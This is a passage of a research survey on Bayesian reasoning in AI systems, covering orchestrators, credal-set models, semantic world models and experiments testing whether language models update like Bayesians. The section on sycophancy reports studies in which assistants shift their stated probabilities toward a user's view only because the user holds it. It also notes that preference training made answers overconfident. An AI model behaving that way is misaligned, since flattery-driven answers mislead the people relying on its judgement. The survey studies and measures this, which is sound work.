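This difference can change the decision. Suppose delivering faulty code costs 40 and handing the job to a human engineer costs 8. If the code has a 0.84 probability of passing, delivering it without testing has an expected cost of about 6.5. Running the tests first lets the orchestrator deliver the code if it passes and hand over the job otherwise, for an expected cost of 1.3 plus the cost of the tests. Testing is therefore worth up to 5.2. With a probability of 0.90, it is worth only 3.2. If the tests cost 4, the orchestrator will run them if it discounts the second review and skip them if it counts that review in full.

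Papamarkou and colleagues suggest learning each agent's weight from its total logarithmic loss L on the past jobs where the orchestrator consulted it, with the weight proportional to e^(−βL). The program that combined 16 weather forecasters used the same idea, but those forecasters all predicted the same days, whereas an orchestrator consults some agents more often than others. An agent that gave the correct outcome a probability of 0.9 on each of 100 jobs has a total loss of 10.5, while one that gave it 0.5 on each of five jobs has a total loss of 3.5. With β = 1, the uninformative agent would get more than 1,000 times as much weight. An engineer could fix this by using average losses or by scoring every agent on the same jobs.

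Papamarkou and colleagues apply the same pattern to diagnosing a failed computer service, where the orchestrator assigns a probability to each possible cause, such as a memory leak or a change in another company's software. In another example, the orchestrator learns over many jobs which agents are good at which tasks.

### What the orchestrator would have to know

Developers today usually direct language models with prompts and fixed workflows. Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge that this works well, especially on short tasks where mistakes are easy to correct, and that there is limited evidence that a lack of explicit probabilities holds these systems back. They expect the need for a Bayesian orchestrator to grow as tasks become longer, mistakes more serious and tools more numerous. Even if researchers made language models Bayesian, they argue, the orchestrator would still have to weigh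 uncertainty about the task against costs.

An engineer could also plan for the worst case, use reinforcement learning, or favour tools whose performance is still uncertain. Papamarkou and colleagues answer that Bayesian decision theory is better for deciding whether more information is worth obtaining. Their argument is convincing if the orchestrator has reasonable probabilities, but the weaknesses they admit mostly concern where those probabilities would come from.

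An agent's message may be several pages long, so nobody can simply write down the probability of receiving it if the code works. The orchestrator would have to estimate this from records of past jobs, and the estimates may be wrong when the jobs change. Agents that share a model or a source of information will make the same mistakes, as MYCIN's warning lights did when they shared a sensor. Calculating the exact value of further information is often too slow, because each answer affects which question to ask next. Users may also find a few probabilities less informative than the agents' written explanations.

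Papamarkou and colleagues propose using approximations, recalibrating regularly, giving doubtful evidence less weight, and having a human take over when confidence is fragile. Giving doubtful evidence less weight is sensible, but it departs from strict conditionalization, and choosing the right weight requires knowing how much the agents' errors overlap.

Papamarkou and colleagues write that coherent decision-making "requires Bayesian principles" at this level. Their examples don't establish a claim that strong. Wald's theorem does give a reason for the parts of a system to act as if they shared a prior, but a carefully designed workflow could achieve that without storing one. The case that a Bayesian orchestrator would be useful is plausible but untested. Papamarkou and colleagues offer only design sketches, which don't demonstrate that it outperforms an ordinary one, and they call for benchmarks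 that would measure success, calibration and cost together. Automated science would be a natural place to try this. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), current systems there usually judge hypotheses by heuristics or experimental scores instead of keeping probabilities for them.

### Keeping disagreement visible

Even a well-designed Bayesian orchestrator has only one probability for each outcome. In *Position: Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential*, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025) argue that this isn't enough. They want a model to start by treating anything as possible and to use data to reduce its ignorance. Its output would be a credal set or something similar. In a self-driving car, a wide set of predictions could make the planning software more cautious, though it would not choose the action.

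They object especially to averaging predictions, as Bayesian neural networks and ensembles (groups of separately trained networks) usually do. Suppose two networks give a fault probabilities of 0.05 and 0.25. The average is 0.15, so running the pump has an expected cost of 7.5, and the monitor runs it rather than paying 10 to stop it. If the monitor instead treats the two predictions as a credal set and uses maximin, it stops the pump, because the worst-case expected cost of running it is 12.5. If both networks had predicted 0.15, the monitor would have kept the pump running under either method.

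An ordinary Bayesian can also represent this disagreement as a distribution over the unknown fault rate. Manchingal and Cuzzolin acknowledge an exception for Bayesian models that put a prior on the prior. But for a single choice, only the average of that distribution matters, as with Cheeseman's two dice. The old dispute about Ellsberg's urn is over whether this is a defect, and better neural networks will not resolve it.

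Manchingal and Cuzzolin illustrate the practical benefit with photographs of a pelican and a pug, from a collection designed to expose overconfident image classifiers. A standard network misidentified both, with 87% and 95% confidence. An epistemic version also misidentified both, but with only 33% confidence in one case and 4% in the other. Lower confidence in errors is useful if the network stays confident when it is right, which these two examples don't test. Broader results of this kind could establish that explicit models of ignorance are useful, but showing that they are essential would also require ruling out that better-calibrated single probabilities provide the same benefit.

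### Do language models need coherent beliefs?

Soru (2026) conjectures in *Semantic Bayesian World Models* that language models can't reach superhuman intelligence while their knowledge consists of statistical associations between strings of text. They would need propositions that keep the same identity in every language, and degrees of belief in those propositions that obey the axioms of probability.

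Soru would build on knowledge graphs, which are databases of simple statements such as "Ferrari is a car". A graph normally either contains a statement or doesn't, but he would attach a probability to each one and let programs exchange these probabilities over the Web. The full model has a vocabulary with logical rules, a prior over possible graphs, and models of how actions change the world and how observations depend on it. Bayes' rule updates the distribution over graphs. Soru borrows the idea that a belief is a prediction from active inference, but notes that active inference's claims about the brain remain contested.

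The logical rules constrain the probabilities, so if A implies B, A can't be more probable than B. Suppose a vision program gives "this is a cup" a probability of 0.9 but "this is a container" only 0.6. Soru would add a layer that replaces such numbers with a consistent pair. If it chose the nearest pair by squared distance, both would become 0.75. This improves the total Brier score whether the object is a cup, some other container or neither. But if there was good evidence for the 0.9, the adjustment discards some of it.

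In one of Soru's examples, a home-security program sees a person with a box at the gate at 22:04. It combines the local burglary rate, the courier's usual delivery hours and the household's orders. If the household cancels an order, the program changes one probability and can trace the effect on its conclusion. This is an advantage over a language model that can't isolate and update a single belief.

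Soru discusses the example of someone who wants to wash their car and asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. He reports that leading language models frequently answer "walk", and shows that a few logical statements give the right answer, "drive", because the car has to be at the car wash. The derivation uses no probabilities, so it supports using explicit symbols but not the claim that credences must be coherent.

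Soru says a language model could refute his conjecture by keeping its credences coherent under paraphrase and translation, and by combining evidence from all the cases a statement covers. That would show that nobody needs to build an external graph, but not that coherence is unnecessary, because the model's credences would be coherent. A better test of whether coherence is necessary would be a model that surpassed people at forecasting, planning and science despite having incoherent credences.

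The proposal also faces the same computational problems as other large probabilistic models. With 1,000 objects and 100 relations between them, there are 10⁸ possible statements. A table giving the probability of each statement conditional on one other has 10¹⁶ entries, and a table conditioning on two others has 10²⁴. Soru expects almost all the entries to be empty and would estimate the ones he needs from related statements, but he lists tractability among the unsolved problems. He reports no experiments. His examples show how coherent beliefs could help, but they do not prove the conjecture or show that a working system would be useful.

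### The programmes compared

The table includes the designs from earlier sections. In several of them, engineers choose the form of uncertainty and the system learns the numbers.

| Programme | Form of uncertainty | Place in the system | Built in or learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | One probability per statement, approximating a posterior | Predictor's output, which separate code checks before release | Target built in; network learns to approximate it |
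| Active inference | Approximate posterior over hidden states | Belief state that guides action | Belief state built in; agent may learn its model |
| Energy-based world models | Energies that need not become probabilities | World model | Use of energies built in; values learned |
| Reinforcement learning from values or policies | None required | No separate place; a network's memory may act as an implicit belief state | Learned, if present |
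| Bayesian orchestration | Probabilities of task outcomes, causes or agents' abilities | Program that directs language models and tools | Update rule built in; reliability of evidence learned |
| Epistemic AI | Credal sets and related measures | Model's outputs or parameters | Form built in; sets learned |
| Semantic Bayesian World Models | Distribution over graphs of statements | Shared store of beliefs | Logical constraints built in; most probabilities learned |
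| AIXI | Weights on all computable environments | Belief state that guides action | Built in |
| Infra-Bayesian agents | Set of scaled probability functions with added constants | Belief state that guides action | Built in |
| NARS and PLN | Two or more numbers per belief | Every stored belief | Rules built in; values learned |

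## Do large language models reason as Bayesians without being built to?

A large language model covers more subjects than any of the programmes in that table. Developers train such a model, usually a kind of neural network called a transformer, to predict text. They don't give it a prior, a credal set or any other theory of belief, so language models are a natural test of whether general competence leads to Bayesian reasoning.

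### Why predicting text might be enough

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. During pre-training, the first stage of training, developers score these probabilities by logarithmic loss, which was also used to score the 16 weather forecasters.

Suppose half of the training documents come from a source that writes 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise writes 0. The other half come from a source that writes 1 with probability 0.2. The documents are not labeled by source. If a document begins 1, 1, 0, the first source is four times as likely as the second to have produced it, so the probability that the first source wrote it is 0.8. The probability that the next digit is a 1 is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68.

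About 68% of the training documents that begin this way continue with a 1. If a model always gives 1 a probability of q after this beginning, its average loss is −0.68 ln q − 0.32 ln(1 − q). The loss is lowest, at 0.627, when q is 0.68. A model that used only the likelier source's probability, 0.8, would have an average loss of 0.667. Training therefore favours the Bayesian answer, although nobody gave the model a description of the two sources or Bayes' rule.

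*Everything Is Prediction* gives the general form of this argument. If z is the hidden source or topic of a text, the best prediction is

p(next token | text so far) = Σ p(next token | z) × p(z | text so far),

where the sum covers every possible z. The second factor is a posterior, which shifts as the model reads more of the text. This would explain in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt while its parameters stay the same. As *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* points out, a network can get the right predictions by many internal procedures. Given examples of a linear relationship, for instance, it might run something like an ordinary curve-fitting algorithm.

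The argument describes the predictor with the lowest possible loss, which a real network only approximates. Even that predictor would copy human errors. If people judge "A and B" more probable than A, it would make the same mistake as often as they do.

Good text prediction can cause errors in tasks that involve no uncertainty. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped by the problem they are trained to solve* discusses a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so each coded message has exactly one correct decoding. Suppose a model estimates that a message fits the correct decoding 100 times better than a similar but wrong sentence. If the wrong sentence is 1,000 times as common in ordinary text, it comes out 10 times as probable under Bayes' rule. A perfect decoder would avoid the error by giving the wrong sentence a likelihood of zero, but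 a network's estimates are rarely that precise.

### Where to look for a model's credence

If someone asks a language model whether a pump is faulty, at least three numbers could count as its credence. One is the probability it gives to "yes" as the next token. Another is the confidence it states, such as "30%". A third can be inferred from its advice. At the earlier costs of 10 and 50, advising someone to keep the pump running makes sense only if the probability of a fault is below 0.2.

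These numbers can differ. A model could give "yes" a probability of 0.4, write "30%", and still advise running the pump. An experiment on token probabilities therefore doesn't show that a model's advice or stated confidence is Bayesian. Researchers can also look for a fourth quantity, a belief state in the network's internal activity.

### Belief states inside small networks

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from artificial sources whose hidden workings they knew. One illustrative source repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a random digit. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point has to work out the current position in the pattern.

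After reading 0, 1, the observer can be sure that the random digit comes next. After reading 1, 0, the observer knows that the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next digit has a 1/2 chance of being 0 in both cases, but the observer's beliefs differ, and so do its predictions for the digit after that. That digit is certain to be 0 in the first case but has only a 1/4 chance of being 0 in the second.

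To test whether transformers encode such beliefs, Shai and colleagues calculated the exact Bayesian belief state for every input sequence. They looked for a linear map from the network's internal activity to those belief states. For a source with three hidden states, the correct beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. The map recovered this fractal from 64 numbers in the network's final layer. It still worked when they fitted it on 20% of the data and checked it on the rest, but it failed when they randomly reassigned the belief states to different inputs.

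A second source had 36 possible belief states, many of which led to the same prediction for the next token. The network spread its beliefs across its layers and kept information about the hidden state that it didn't need to predict the next token. Distances between the correct belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's internal versions of them, compared with 31% for differences in next-token predictions.

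This is good evidence that training on prediction alone can produce something like an explicit belief state. But each network learned only one small artificial source, and a map that recovers beliefs from a network's activity doesn't prove that the network uses them.

### Teaching a language model with a Bayesian's guesses

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested full-sized language models on choices instead of token sequences. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights to a simulated user, then learned which one the user preferred. Each of the 624 possible users had fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. For comparison, a program started with equal probabilities for all 624 and applied Bayes' rule exactly. It was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after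 five.

The language models did much worse. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 scored 37% after both one round and five. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 45% to 51%. Human participants, whom Qiu and colleagues tested with a smaller set of users, rose from 39% to 47%. Neither asking the models to reason step by step nor extending the task to 30 rounds made a meaningful difference.

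Qiu and colleagues then gave three smaller models extra training. One version of each model learned from conversations in which an assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. The other learned from the Bayesian program's recommendations, which were often wrong in the early rounds. The table lists each model's final accuracy with no extra training, after training on correct answers, and after training on Bayesian answers, in that order.

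| Model | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37%, 61%, 76% | 37%, 53%, 66% | 54%, 61%, 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38%, 62%, 75% | 41%, 56%, 65% | 59%, 63%, 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37%, 53%, 68% | 36%, 48%, 59% | 43%, 66%, 69% |

The extra training used only flights, so the gains on hotels and real shopping products are evidence of a more general skill. The models learned more from the Bayesian's answers, including the wrong ones, than from correct answers, because the Bayesian's answer always depends on the evidence so far. The correct answer in the first round depends on what the user wants, which nobody can know yet, so a model trained on correct answers is learning from guesses that no evidence could support.

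The Bayesian-trained models did better than the Bayesian program with human users, whose choices didn't always match their stated preferences. The program judged each set of preferences by whether it was compatible with the user's choices, so one careless choice could count heavily against the right answer. This is a known weakness of exact Bayesian updating when it relies on wrong assumptions.

The experiment suggests that these language models were not already good Bayesians, but it also shows that they could learn to behave much more like Bayesians without changes to their architecture.

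### Does the trained model use its beliefs?

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal activity of the models that Qiu and colleagues had trained, focusing on Gemma 2 9B. The version trained on Bayesian answers agreed with the exact Bayesian program in 84% of cases, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. Its errors were also more sensible. When it disagreed with the program, it gave the program's second choice an average probability of 52% and the worst flight 17%. The other version gave them 48% and 26%.

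They could decode approximate Bayesian beliefs about the user from the middle layers of both versions. To test whether the model used these beliefs, they averaged its internal activity over 500 users with, for example, a strong preference for cheap flights, and blended the result into its activity for a different user. A model that acts on its beliefs should then change its recommendation whenever the Bayesian program would, and otherwise keep it. The Bayesian-trained version scored 77% on this test, where 50% is chance. The other version scored only 52%, even though its beliefs could also be decoded. Even in the Bayesian-trained version, beliefs could still be decoded from upper layers where changing them no longer affected the recommendation.

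This makes the earlier result on small networks harder to interpret, since a network can carry a Bayesian belief without acting on it.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also fed the decoded beliefs into an exact expected-utility calculation. This raised the Bayesian-trained version's agreement with the program only from 84% to 86%, so its own choices were already about as good as those beliefs allowed. The other version's agreement rose from 69% to 78%.

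Unlike the program, the Bayesian-trained model doesn't seem to update one round at a time. When the researchers blocked its internal connections so that information could pass only from each round to the next, agreement fell to 56%. When they let it gather evidence from all the rounds at once, agreement was 68%. In theory, both procedures give the same posterior. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the model is partly Bayesian inside but "not a genuine Bayesian decision maker".

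### Predictions that drift without new data

If a language model treats examples in its prompt as a Bayesian would, its predictions should pass a test based on martingales, which are sequences whose expected next value equals their current value. A Bayesian who initially considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely, then sees 15 heads in 50 tosses, gives heads a probability of 16/52, or about 0.308, on the next toss.

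Suppose the Bayesian invents the next toss by drawing from its own prediction, adds it to the record as if it were real, and predicts again. An invented head raises the predicted probability of heads to 17/53, while a tail lowers it to 16/53. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is still 16/52. An invented toss contains no information, so it shouldn't change the prediction on average, however many tosses the Bayesian invents.

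Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran this test on models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Given 50 coin tosses, the models generated either 25 or 100 more. With 25, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, though GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coins. With 100, departures were more common. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a version written in ordinary language about patients' symptoms and diseases.

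Falck and colleagues also checked whether the models' uncertainty shrank at the right rate as they saw more data. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, it shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's would, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen only a few tosses.

Small errors add up over a long test, so Falck and colleagues kept most of their tests short and looked for large departures from Bayesian behaviour. Their results rule out exact Bayesian inference in these models, but systems designed to be Bayesian can fail this kind of test too. Papamarkou and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Pituk and colleagues in which approximate Bayesian neural networks failed to update consistently.

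The failures matter in practice when a model fills in missing data. In an example from Falck and colleagues, a drug company halfway through a trial asks a language model to simulate the remaining patients. If the model's predictions drift as it adds simulated patients, the trial's apparent result will depend on how many it adds, even though simulated patients provide no new information about the drug.

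### What the departures cost

A Bayesian reasoner that treats the order of coin tosses as irrelevant makes the same prediction whatever order it reads them in, but language models' predictions often change with the order. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that this rules out exact Bayesian inference and ask how much accuracy the models lose by departing from it.

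Suppose the correct Bayesian probability of heads is 0.6, and a model gives 0.7 when it reads the tosses in one order and 0.5 when it reads them in another. The average of the two is correct, but either answer alone has an expected logarithmic loss about 0.03 bits higher than that of 0.6. Chlon and colleagues prove that the expected extra loss from using one order is always the sum of two parts, the extra loss of the average prediction and a further loss from not averaging. In this example the first part is zero, so the model is Bayesian only when its predictions are averaged over the two orders.

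They measured the extra loss in two versions of Qwen2.5 after 256 examples, mixing a 1% share of uniform guessing into the models' probabilities.

| Model | Two possible symbols | Four possible symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.020 bits | 0.039 bits |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.011 bits | 0.022 bits |

These are small losses, but after 256 examples almost any sensible method will predict something close to the observed frequencies, so smaller samples are a better test. Someone who uses only the observed frequencies gives a symbol that hasn't appeared yet a probability of zero, and their loss is infinite if it then appears. With four symbols, this risk exists in every case after one example and in 75% of cases after 16. The language models gave unseen symbols some probability, as a Bayesian would, and their predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones than to the raw frequencies, by the largest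 margin when there were few examples.

The results of Chlon et al. and Falck et al. are compatible, because a tiny error at each step can make the next prediction only slightly worse but still produce a noticeable drift when a model predicts from its own output for 100 steps.

### Stated probabilities

Language models also state probabilities when asked, and these can be inconsistent. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths asked models for the probabilities of related events and checked whether the answers followed rules implied by the axioms of probability. For example, the probabilities of "A and B" and "A and not B" should add up to the probability of A. The models' answers often broke such rules, in ways that resembled human errors.

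Zhu and Griffiths suggest that incoherent answers could come from a coherent source. Suppose a reasoner draws four samples from a coherent distribution and guards against extreme answers by adding one imaginary case for the event and one against. If A has a probability of 0.9, its average report is (3.6 + 1)/6, or 0.77. If "A and B" and "A and not B" each have a probability of 0.45, the average report for each is 0.47, and the two add up to 0.93 rather than 0.77. This is only one possible explanation, but it means we can't tell from violations in a model's written answers whether it has a coherent belief state behind them.

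Training can also improve coherence without adding new facts about the world. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, trained small language models on artificial texts and found that the models' degrees of belief were inconsistent. Further training on the models' own texts gradually brought their beliefs closer to the probability axioms.

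Assistants' tendency to agree with their users, called sycophancy, adds another source of error in conversation. But a user's opinion may be real evidence, so some movement towards it can be rational. To separate sycophancy from rational updating, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, ask a model for its prior, likelihoods and posterior, then compare that posterior with the one Bayes' rule gives from the model's own prior and likelihoods.

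Suppose a model assigns an outcome a prior of 0.4, and assigns some evidence a probability of 0.6 if the outcome will happen and 0.3 if it won't. Its posterior should then be 0.24/0.42, or about 0.57. If its answer is 0.60 when nobody offers an opinion, 0.65 when an unnamed person predicts the outcome, and 0.80 when the user does, then the answer rises from 0.65 to 0.80 only because the opinion is the user's.

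Atwell and colleagues applied the method to forecasts of how conversations would end and to judgements of morality and cultural acceptability, and found clear sycophantic shifts. Sycophancy usually increased the departure from Bayes' rule in models that already overreacted to evidence, but in models that underreacted, it could bring the answer closer to the Bayesian one for the wrong reason. Training the models to give answers consistent with their own priors and likelihoods reduced both sycophancy and Bayesian error.

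The method works without anyone knowing the right answer, but for the same reason it can't detect a bad prior. It also doesn't settle how much weight a user's opinion deserves. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) warns that reducing sycophancy without deciding this makes models less responsive to their context in general, including when the user is right.

### What later training does to calibration

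The log-loss argument applies only to pre-training. Developers then train most assistants further, partly on people's preferences between answers, and a confident answer may please people more than an accurately hedged one. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that, on a set of multiple-choice questions, the average gap between the model's token probabilities and its accuracy rose from 0.007 after pre-training to 0.074 after the later training.

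This change was in token probabilities and may not carry over to the probabilities that models state in words. Atwell and colleagues cite evidence that stated probabilities can be better calibrated. Someone deciding how far to trust an assistant may therefore do better to ask it for a percentage than to read its token probabilities. A remedy also does not have to involve a Bayesian architecture, since developers can reward stated probabilities with a proper scoring rule during later training.

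### Accuracy, coherence and scale

Forecasting tests stated probabilities against real events. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from its ForecastBench competition, which adjusts for question difficulty. The best language model had a Brier score of 0.101, where lower is better, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. An AI system has also won a seasonal Cup on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first time.

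Such competitions give little direct reward for coherence. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.60 and its negation 0.45. The nearest coherent pair, 0.575 and 0.425, has a better Brier score whatever happens, as the accuracy argument guarantees, but only by about 0.0006 per forecast. The gap between the best model and the superforecasters was 0.020, about 32 times as much. Larger violations worsen the score more, but better information or judgement can easily improve it more than removing small inconsistencies.

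Language models that give more coherent forecasts also tend to be more accurate. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Daniel Paleka and colleagues asked models logically related questions and measured how much a trader could earn from contradictions in the answers. Models whose answers allowed less profit generally had better Brier scores on real events. Coherence is therefore a useful early sign of accuracy, because researchers can check it before the events happen. But more capable models could be better at both for separate reasons, so the correlation doesn't show that coherence made them accurate.

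The best evidence of a causal link is the flight experiment, where training on a Bayesian program's answers improved both agreement with Bayes' rule and accuracy. But in that task Bayes' rule was the best possible strategy, and the program had the right list of hypotheses. Soru expects superhuman forecasting, planning and science to require coherent credences too. GPT-4 doesn't fit well with the idea that competence in general requires coherent credences, since it was among the most capable models of its time and still failed simple martingale tests.

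Larger models are often closer to the Bayesian standard. Without extra training, Llama 3 scored 38% on the flight task with 8 billion parameters and 58% with 70 billion, and Qwen 2.5 scored 37% with 7 billion and 49% with 32 billion. Gemma 2 barely improved, from 37% to 40%, when its size tripled. Qwen 2.5's extra loss on simple sequences roughly halved between 7 and 14 billion parameters.

In the martingale tests on coin tosses, however, the largest GPT-3 model did better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. Falck and colleagues suggest that training GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to follow instructions may be the cause. If so, scale can improve Bayesian prediction while this later training undoes some of the gain. The martingale, flight and internal-activity experiments all used models much weaker than the strongest of 2026, so they can't show whether today's most capable systems are also the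 most coherent.
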